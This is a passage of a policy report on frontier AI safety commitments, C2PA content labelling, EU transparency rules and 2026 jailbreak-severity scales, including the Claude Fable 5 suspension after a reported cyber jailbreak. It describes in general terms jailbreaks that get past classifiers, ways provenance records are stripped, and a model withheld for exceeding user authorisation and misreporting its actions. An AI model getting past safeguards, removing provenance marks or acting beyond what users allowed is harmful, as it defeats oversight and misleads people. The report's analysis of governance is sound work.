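The September text widened the scope but loosened some of the duties. Companies had to pay attention to dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". They could also limit red-teaming and information-sharing to what was consistent with their contracts. Because a new model is compared with the best one its company has *produced*, a company that keeps a very strong model to itself could, on a literal reading, release a slightly weaker one outside the commitments. This gap matters more now that developers sometimes withhold their strongest models.

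### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed at Seoul, including Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page listed 20 organisations by 7 February 2025.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, sets out eight numbered commitments. Under the first four, a company promises to assess a model's severe risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to monitor how close the model is to them. It promises to explain how its safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it promises not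 to develop or deploy the model at all.

The other four commitments concern how the company carries this out. It agrees to keep improving its methods, assign named roles and enough resources to the work, tell the public how it is implementing the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play. It may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

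The promise not to deploy goes well beyond anything in the White House texts. Its weakness is that companies set the thresholds themselves, so a company that sets them high enough may never have to hold a model back. Companies should take input from "trusted actors", including their own governments as appropriate, but no one has to approve the thresholds.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause may conflict with this promise. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that Anthropic cited collective action problems, and that METR's policy director feared that giving up clear-cut thresholds could let risk rise gradually. Anthropic can point to a clause in the Seoul text that allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. But that clause concerns how companies meet the commitments,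 and is hard to read as permission to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds.

### How many signatories published a framework

The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that developers would publish them "unless they have already done so". The Seoul text similarly restates the White House commitments as "current best practices". *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary from the time, summarized the agreement as a promise to write responsible scaling policies, the kind of document Anthropic already had.

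The promise required much more of the other 13 original signatories. The Seoul pledge was therefore stricter for its least careful members than the Forum's brief on biological weapons, which recorded an existing consensus.

By the latest count, from December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The count also excludes IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework was for AI that runs on devices. Zhang and colleagues also count eight signatories that failed to keep the promise. All six Forum members had a framework, compared with six of the other 14 signatories.

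The timing suggests that the pledge had some effect, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025. Every company on METR's list of twelve is also a Seoul signatory. This overlap is subject to selection bias, because companies willing to write a framework had less reason to refuse to sign. New laws were also on the way in Europe and California. Even so, publicly promising to meet a deadline probably led several companies to write frameworks they would otherwise have written later or not at all.

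The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported soon after the Paris summit that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Meta was named even though it had published a framework by then. SaferAI's low scores for the twelve frameworks, described earlier, also suggest that many companies met the deadline with rather thin documents.

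This record would not reassure a developer deciding whether to trust its rivals. In the earlier example of two developers, each needed to be more than two thirds sure that the other would test. Only 60 per cent of the Seoul signatories published a framework, and publishing one is much easier than delaying a launch. A developer whose only serious rivals belong to the Forum has better grounds for trust, but no developer has yet had to publicly delay a launch to keep its promise.

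In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, made a similar pledge through a state-backed industry alliance, promising to assess the safety of models before making them public. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. The others may have run evaluations privately, as DeepSeek reportedly did.

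### Scores for keeping the White House pledge

The most thorough check on the White House commitments is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they used each company's flagship. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

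The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple last with four.

| Company | Score (%) | Signed | Joined the Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 | July 2023 | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | 80 | July 2023 | July 2023 |
| Google | 77 | July 2023 | July 2023 |
| Microsoft | 73 | July 2023 | July 2023 |
| Amazon | 67 | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Meta | 67 | July 2023 | May 2024 |
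| IBM | 53 | September 2023 | |
| Nvidia | 50 | September 2023 | |
| Salesforce | 50 | September 2023 | |
| Palantir | 47 | September 2023 | |
| Cohere | 43 | September 2023 | |
| Scale AI | 40 | September 2023 | |
| Adobe | 37 | September 2023 | |
| Inflection | 37 | July 2023 | |
| Stability AI | 37 | September 2023 | |
| Apple | 13 | July 2024 | |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those figures use the zero given for Palantir in the study's text. The study's detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent and Palantir's overall score from 37 to 47. A low score here is weak evidence of poor security, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public and some of the signatories barely develop models. Only the commitment on reports obliged companies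 to publish anything, so a company could keep several of the other commitments and still score zero on them.

The companies' average score on red-teaming, the commitment closest to a release decision, was 35 per cent. Seven companies showed that they did red-teaming internally, and eight showed that they used outsiders. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had covered every kind of risk the commitment lists.

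The highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated sound and pictures, is misleading because half of the companies had no model that produced either and received full scores by default. Without the four indicators for this commitment, the overall average falls to 47 per cent. Every company also passed the indicator on joining a forum because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

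The pledge's wording made some judgements close to arbitrary. Wang and colleagues had to decide, for example, what counts as protecting children. They gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Some companies have published accounts of how they kept the pledge, and Wang and colleagues dispute parts of them. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave no credit for information that was already public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the programme covers its AI systems. The researchers praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each promise beside what the company has done about it.

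A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did. The researchers supplemented their manual search with an automated one that looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn credit for something it did before signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done on each commitment about six months after such a pledge, partly to show whether they acted differently because of the pledge.

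### Why Forum members came top

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. If membership were unrelated to the scores, the chance of the members taking all six top places would be one in 8,008, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But membership overlaps with several other differences between the companies.

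Early signing is the hardest to separate from membership because all six Forum members signed in July 2023, and Inflection was the only other company that did. The July signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Inflection's low score is weak evidence that membership matters more than early signing, because it is a single company and had little reason to keep documenting its models after Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better.

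What a company sells may explain its ranking better than its size does. Apple is as large as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which can afford large teams to test models and write reports. It still came last, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic and OpenAI are much smaller than Apple and came first. Developers whose main product is a powerful general-purpose model have more to test and more reason to publish the results than companies such as Adobe or Salesforce, which mostly put AI into other software.

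A more serious problem for the comparison is that companies used to publishing would be more likely both to join the Forum and to score well, even if membership had no effect on them. The Forum admits only companies that publish guidelines on evaluating and reducing risk, and the study scores companies on what they publish.

Membership also raised scores directly. One indicator is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information on risks, and most of the companies that passed did so through the Frontier Model Forum. Leaving out that indicator only reduces the gap between members and others from 34 percentage points to 32.

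Amazon's and Meta's scores are a reason to doubt that membership explains most of the gap. The two companies had belonged to the Forum for only seven months when the study stopped collecting evidence, but they scored 26 points above the average non-member. It seems unlikely that they gained most of that lead in seven months. The four founders scored higher still, at 78 per cent on average. Their longer membership could explain this, but it could also be that the most careful companies founded the Forum.

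Applying the same 30 indicators to what the companies had published by June 2023 would help to settle the question. If members had then averaged 60 per cent and outsiders 27, both groups would have gained about 14 points since, and there would be no sign that membership helped. If members had started at 45 and outsiders at 38, members would have gained 29 points and outsiders only 3, which would be much better evidence that membership helped.

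Even those figures would not separate the Forum's effect from that of the White House pledge for the founders, who signed the pledge and announced the Forum in the same week. Amazon and Meta are more useful cases because they signed the pledge ten months before joining the Forum. A researcher could score them just before May 2024 and again a year later, then compare the change with any change at Nvidia or Cohere over the same period. Wang and colleagues have published the sources behind every score, so the researcher could do much of this by dating the documents. With only two late joiners, the result would be suggestive at best.

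### Late and incomplete system cards

The same study uses seven indicators to assess public reporting in the documents that accompanied companies' models, and only Anthropic met them all. Amazon and Google did not report the adversarial testing they used to decide whether a model was fit to deploy, and Meta omitted both this testing and the risks to society. Microsoft reported neither its safety evaluations nor the risks to society. Apple met only one indicator, by describing what its model could do.

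Even OpenAI missed two of the seven, on limitations and appropriate uses. The researchers counted only limitations specific to the model, so general warnings that AI makes mistakes received no credit. That is a reasonable reading of the commitment, which asks for "significant limitations in performance", but a more generous scorer might have passed OpenAI on limitations.

Critics would find it harder to use the White House text against a late card. Companies promised reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", but the text doesn't say when the reports are due. A developer could open a model to everyone, call it a preview, publish the card a month later and still claim to have kept its promise. The expectation that a card appears on launch day comes from industry practice. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes system cards and red-teaming before launch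 as part of what became the standard way to release a model.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in preview in March 2025, shows why the date matters. According to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, its model card reported a notable improvement at assisting with high-impact cyberattacks, enough to pass Google's "early warning alert threshold". Under the Seoul commitments, developers are supposed to monitor how close a model is to a dangerous level. A customer or security researcher with access to the model but not the card could not have known that it had passed Google's threshold.

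Critics have less to cite against xAI. The company never signed the White House commitments, so the promise to publish reports did not directly apply to Grok 4, which it released in 2025. It did sign the Seoul commitments, in which companies affirmed that they would follow current best practices, including public reports on what their models can do and where they fail. But the Seoul text covers these reports in a single clause and, unlike the White House commitments, doesn't list what they should contain. Critics of a thin or missing model card from xAI would have to argue from that clause and from what other developers normally publish.

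### Changing a release and judging one

No company is known to have tested for longer, restricted access or delayed a launch to keep the White House or Seoul commitments. In the clearest cases of restraint in 2026, companies gave other reasons. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company's own high standard and does not mention a promise to a government. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to defensive cybersecurity work with selected partners because of the model's ability to find software flaws.

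Developers had also held models back before any of these pledges existed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released progressively larger versions until the complete model came out in November. A developer that is worried enough about a model may therefore restrict it without having promised to, so the pledges would have to explain something that such worry does not in order to count as a cause.

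The pledges have been more useful for judging companies than the papers of the Partnership on AI or the Frontier Model Forum. The Midas Project, METR and Wang and colleagues all checked signatories against the pledges, whereas outside assessors have rarely used the papers this way. This is probably partly because governments made companies sign individually and in public. It is much easier to report that Mistral AI promised a framework by February 2025 and did not publish one than to accuse a company of neglecting guidance it helped write but never agreed to follow.

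Outsiders also look more closely now. The May 2024 commentary on the Seoul text said that people noticed which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans said or whether companies followed them. The later assessments are much more detailed, though they still rely on what companies choose to publish.

Criticism after one release could still affect the next. A company embarrassed by a late card might publish its next one on launch day, or give outside testers more time so that it has something to report. Researchers could look for this by measuring the days between each launch and its card, and checking whether the delay shrinks more at companies that faced public complaints than at others. A shorter delay would show that the pledge had improved disclosure. Showing that it had changed the release decision would also require evidence from inside the company, such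 as a launch date that moved because the testing or the card wasn't ready.

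## Labels for generated media: the C2PA specification

Checks on the government pledges depended on company disclosures, but anyone with a picture's file can see whether it has a C2PA label. The C2PA specification is a good case for testing whether a precisely worded standard influences releases more than general guidance does.

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-authentication company Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021. In its founding announcement, C2PA (2021) said it would unify the technical work of two earlier projects, one led by Adobe that gave creators a way to claim authorship and one led by Microsoft and the BBC that dealt with disinformation in the news. Convincing image generators reached the public only in 2022, so labelling their output was a later use for C2PA's format.

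### How the label works

When software that follows the specification makes or edits a file, it writes a record of what it did, including the tool and the kind of edit. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents that changes if the contents change, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use a matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Each edit can add to the record. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gives the example of a generated image of a caterpillar to which a user adds a Santa hat, with the record covering both the original image and the edit.

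C2PA calls these labels Content Credentials. A website can display them as a small "CR" icon, which viewers can tap to see who made the image, when, and with what tools, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI to steer content authentication group C2PA*. If a site shows no icon, the viewer has to upload the file to a checking tool. Valid Content Credentials show where a file came from, but not whether the picture is accurate or the caption is true.

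The signature makes the record hard to forge but doesn't keep it attached to the picture, so a missing label is not evidence that a picture is real. The record is metadata, stored in the same file as the picture. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so the new file has no record. Re-encoding, for example to compress a video, also creates a new file, and the record is lost unless the software copies it. In 2024 OpenAI warned that most social media platforms removed metadata from uploads, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI joins Meta in labeling AI generated images*.

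### OpenAI's images, videos and text

OpenAI put its image model DALL·E 3 into ChatGPT in October 2023 without C2PA records and added them in February 2024. In OpenAI's examples, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI equips DALL-E 3 with C2PA metadata*, the records made image files 3 to 32 per cent larger and had a negligible effect on speed. OpenAI joined the coalition's steering committee on 7 May 2024.

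When OpenAI joined, it promised to label the output of Sora, its video model, once the model launched broadly. It did so in December 2024, when it opened Sora to paying customers. Videos from the Sora app, released in September 2025, had a visible watermark as well as the hidden record, but Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reports that tutorials on removing the watermark appeared within a week.

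The hidden record was also unreliable. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which a video kept its record when saved with Sora's download button and lost it when saved by right-clicking. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, disputes OpenAI's claim that all Sora videos had a record. It reports one user's test, in which only videos downloaded without the visible watermark had one. The user thought the omission mattered little because the record is so easy to erase.

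OpenAI is not known to have delayed any of these launches to add the labels. DALL·E 3 came out without them. Sora had them from its public launch, so the standard changed what OpenAI released.

By August 2024 OpenAI had developed a watermark for text but was withholding it. A text watermark slightly biases a model's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that software can detect. OpenAI said the method was highly accurate, but that people could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that watermarking could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. These objections are reasonable, but OpenAI had already adopted C2PA records for images, which are just as easy to remove.

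In October 2026 OpenAI extended its labelling to text in the European Union "to comply with the EU AI Act", according to an update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025, since updated) reports that the text watermark operates only in the EU or where someone opts in. This regional difference is strong evidence that the law caused the change.

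### Audits of the platforms

In October 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested whether platforms showed the labels they had promised. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about 33 per cent. Pinterest had the highest rate, 55 per cent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled videos from its own tool but no other AI videos.

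In a test recorded in the AI Incident Database, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and it put the notice in the description, where few viewers would see it. All eight platforms removed the C2PA record from the file.

Indicator published its second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, in March 2026. The publication made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), by the news industry standards body IPTC, reports which developers' labels the platforms recognised.

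| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Labels recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from Google and OpenAI, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All from OpenAI; missed Meta images that Instagram caught |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta images that Instagram caught |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

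LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score but missed different labels. If each developer's tools produced about a third of the items, a platform that detected all of two developers' labels and none of the third's would score 67 per cent. Much of the failure was therefore systematic, and engineers could fix it.

AI Forensics, a research group, looked at posts already on TikTok in 2025 instead of uploading its own. About half of the posts with AI imagery in its search results had labels. The group couldn't separate TikTok's automatic labels from those that uploaders added themselves, so its figure is weaker evidence about C2PA than Indicator's figures are.

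### Why a compliant file may show no label

A developer has followed the specification once it attaches a valid record. For viewers to see a label, the user must then save the file in a way that keeps the record, and the platform must preserve the record, read it and display the label. If each of the four steps worked 80 per cent of the time, viewers would see a label on about 41 per cent of items. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data internally without showing it to users.

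Two companies can also follow the same standard and still be unable to read each other's records. Google and OpenAI used different versions of the specification, and IPTC found that Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler records. Meta instead marked its images with an older IPTC field, which LinkedIn did not check. Instagram, which Meta owns, seemed to check that field but not C2PA records. IPTC recommends that developers use both the field and C2PA records.

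Meta joined the C2PA steering committee in September 2024 (C2PA, 2024). Eighteen months later, Indicator found no sign of C2PA records on images and videos from Meta's meta.ai service. A company can evidently help run the standard without using it in one of its main products.

Developers could close part of the gap themselves. Viewers can see a visible mark without any action by the platform, but OpenAI adds one to still images only if the user asks, according to its *C2PA in ChatGPT images*. In May 2026 the company began adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to its images. SynthID is embedded in the pixels and can survive a screenshot, but it holds less information than a C2PA record. A platform also still has to check for it and tell viewers the result.

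### Are labels without enforcement symbolic?

Nemecek and colleagues argue that watermarking, as companies now practise it, risks being symbolic compliance. Laws require "robust" marks without defining how much editing a mark must survive, so a company can take credit for a weak mark and nobody can prove that it fell short. A company that adopts a better mark must either publish its detector, which attackers can use to practise removing the mark, or keep the detector private and run a secure checking service. It may also lose customers to a rival that marks nothing.

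To show how much the marks vary, the researchers generated five samples each of text, sound, images and video, then altered them in ordinary ways, such as paraphrasing a text or speeding up a recording. Detectors found the watermark in nine of the ten original text and sound samples but in only one of 20 altered versions. For images and video, they found it in all ten originals and 19 of 20 altered versions. The test was tiny and mostly used open models as substitutes for commercial products. Still, it suggests that a legal threshold would have some effect, because some current methods would pass and others would fail.

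Anyone can check C2PA records without the developer's permission, so one of these criticisms does not apply to them, but the criticism about durability applies much more strongly. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its second audit confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

One defense of C2PA is that a common format has to exist before a law can require it. Nemecek and colleagues accept a version of this, writing that a rule cannot cite a benchmark that does not exist. They point to the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Act names no web standard, but its implementing rules require websites to follow published accessibility guidelines. On this view, C2PA's main achievement is having a tested format ready for regulators.

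That is a good reason to write a format without waiting for a law, but not to leave it unenforced for long. C2PA published its full specification in January 2022, and nearly four years later the platforms in Indicator's first audit still left two thirds of AI posts unlabelled.

### The European Union's rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the companies that develop generative systems, to mark output so that software can detect it. Deployers, the organisations that use such systems professionally, must tell people about deepfakes and about some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Providers of systems already on the market received an extension until 2 December. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that the extension did not postpone the deployers' duties.

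The Act leaves the choice of technique open, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is more specific. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, charities and governments. OpenAI says in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) that it contributed to the code.

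Providers that sign the code agree to use signed metadata and an invisible watermark, so that one can make up for the other's weakness. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) writes that no other technology meets the code's description of the metadata. Signatories must also offer the public a free way to check for their marks. Fact-checkers now have to try each developer's tool in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to provide a way to find the right one.

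The code is a voluntary way to comply with Article 50, which is binding. The Commission has judged the code adequate for showing compliance and says enforcement will focus on whether signatories adhere to it. The code thus gives the C2PA format near-official standing, though a company may use other means if it can show that they satisfy the Act.

The European Commission (2026) lists 266 organisations that had signed by 18 November 2026, including 103 that signed the section for providers. Signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Amazon, xAI or Adobe. Adobe helped to found C2PA, so signing is a poor measure of support for labels.

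Article 50 may still leave viewers without labels. A person who posts a fake video for fun is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal use, and a platform that only hosts the video did not generate it. The code's instruction to keep existing marks applies when signatories' AI systems transform a file, not when a social network strips the marks while compressing uploads. IPTC expects coming laws in California and elsewhere to require platforms to keep them.

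### The five tests applied to C2PA

The timing is more consistent with influence on a release decision for C2PA than for the Partnership on AI or the Frontier Model Forum. C2PA published its full specification two years before OpenAI began using the format to label images. The specification explains how OpenAI labelled its images more than why it started in February 2024. OpenAI had promised the White House the previous summer that it would help users recognise AI-generated media, and Meta also announced labelling plans in February.

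The specification set strict rules for what a record must contain, and image generators did not produce such records when C2PA wrote it. But C2PA members did not have to attach them, as Meta's case shows. Even full compliance would not affect most of the release decision.

What developers gave up to adopt C2PA is weak evidence that it influenced their release decisions. OpenAI accepted slightly larger files, and no developer is known to have delayed a launch for C2PA. OpenAI adopted the C2PA label voluntarily but withheld its text watermark, which had more serious drawbacks, until European law required marking.

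Indicator's second audit found wide differences among members of the C2PA steering committee. It can't be used to compare members with outsiders, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all sat on the committee. Google attached C2PA records more consistently than it had in the first audit, but it had been on the committee throughout, so joining cannot explain the improvement.

C2PA's influence is clearest in the reasons companies state for their decisions. OpenAI names the specification in its image and video announcements, which links a shared standard to a product more directly than the other AI bodies' papers have. Journalists and standards experts also use it as a baseline when they criticise Meta for leaving out provenance records or platforms for hiding them. These critics object to how companies label a model's output, but they have not argued that a developer should have held back a model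 because a label was missing.

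## The 2026 scale for rating jailbreaks

In June 2026, one of the most capable AI models was taken off the market for almost three weeks because of a reported jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its developer's safeguards. Some jailbreaks give attackers little they couldn't find elsewhere, while others could give them real help with an attack. AI companies had no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks when the US government had to judge how serious this one was.

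### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would probably reach nothing harmful.

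Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and on 12 June placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* (Gold, 2026) reports that the ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the order unprecedented.

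Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over such narrow findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

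The government also objected to Anthropic's response. CNAS writes that the order came after the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A severity scale might have helped the two sides agree on how dangerous the jailbreak was, but not on how quickly a developer has to act while the danger is still uncertain.

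Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more ordinary programming work. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers approved of the safeguards that had prompted the order, so it is hard to tell what standard Fable 5 had failed or later met.

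On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Ratings available in June

Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the industry had no consensus on how to describe a jailbreak's severity objectively, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but other evidence supports the claim. Gold found no transparent, consistent framework for regulating AI in the United States, and quoted Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, who accepted that national security requires discretion but criticised "the absence of any meaningful process".

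Individual organisations did have scales. The security company 0DIN had published one by November 2025. *Quantifying the Unruly* describes it as a way to score jailbreaks on severity, flexibility and real-world impact. Developers also graded the reports they received, often using private rubrics. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that a finding in one developer's top category might barely interest another.

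Members of the Frontier Model Forum were already exchanging collections of jailbreaks, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. But in September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page still listed no method for rating jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic published a draft scale at the start of July, after working on it with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other Glasswing partners. The company whose researchers had reported the jailbreak therefore helped write the scale for judging future ones. The draft covers only cybersecurity and sorts jailbreaks into five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

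A jailbreak's level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

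The grader adds the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise the grader may raise the provisional level but never lower it. The grader may raise it, for example, because a single output is dangerous enough to matter by itself, the weakness will take a long time to fix, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others.

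The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and made it find the flaw when no other tool could. The jailbreak would rate as severe, because the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems. A jailbreak that makes a model find the same flaw today would rate CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains nothing.

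The same reasoning favours Anthropic when applied to Amazon's report. If many weaker models could find the same flaws, the capability gain and the severity were both close to zero. Anthropic had therefore drafted a scale that, by its own test results, gives a very low rating to the jailbreak that shut down its product. This makes the testing behind the capability score important, though it doesn't make the scale wrong. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, so a technique that had so far produced only easy flaws might also have produced hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, but the draft doesn't list uncertainty about how far a technique reaches as a reason for raising a level.

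Anthropic also promised to begin preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. In June the government had wanted immediate action on something far less serious, so Anthropic and the government could have accepted the same rating and still disagreed about how to respond.

### The Forum's version 1.0

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework for rating jailbreaks in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The scores add up to a final rating, from low to critical.

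The capability gain score sets both a floor and a ceiling on how far the other components can move the rating. These limits might be needed because a simple sum can rank jailbreaks badly. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three components, for a total of 10, while another scores 3 for capability gain and 1 on each of the others, for a total of 6. Ranked by total, a famous trick that barely helps an attacker would come above an obscure one that unlocks nearly everything the model can do. The ceiling keeps the famous trick's rating from rising too high, and the floor keeps the other's from falling too low.

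A score of zero means that a developer should still deal with the jailbreak, but through ordinary measures such as a platform's usage policies and standard security ratings.

The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari adds in *Explained* that the Forum will test this version against different jailbreaks before refining it.

The two texts differ in some details, but Tom's Hardware calls them strikingly similar. It could not confirm that Anthropic had a part in the second. Anthropic and the three partners it named all belong to the Forum.

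| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score for capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| What earns it | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Attacks about as capable as those of the same model without safeguards |
| No capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Score of zero; ordinary measures apply |
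| Lowest score for breadth or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on one action or target and can't be adapted |
| Lowest score for discovery | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps the technique secret | Very high computing costs, privileged access or specialised infrastructure |

The new definition of the highest capability score could change some ratings. Anthropic's definition is based on how much the output would help an expert, while the Forum's is based on how much of the model's full ability the jailbreak releases. A complete jailbreak of a model only slightly better than existing tools might therefore score low under Anthropic's definition and high under the Forum's. The Forum's definition puts more pressure on a developer whose safeguards fail completely, even if its model is not the most dangerous available.

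Secrecy may also count for less in the Forum's version. Anthropic gives a technique zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, even though someone else might find it the next day. The Forum instead considers the money, access and equipment needed to find the technique.

Tom's Hardware does not mention an equivalent of Anthropic's rule that graders may raise a rating but not lower it. If the Forum has dropped that rule, the final version will depend even more on an accurate capability score.

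### A reference point that moves

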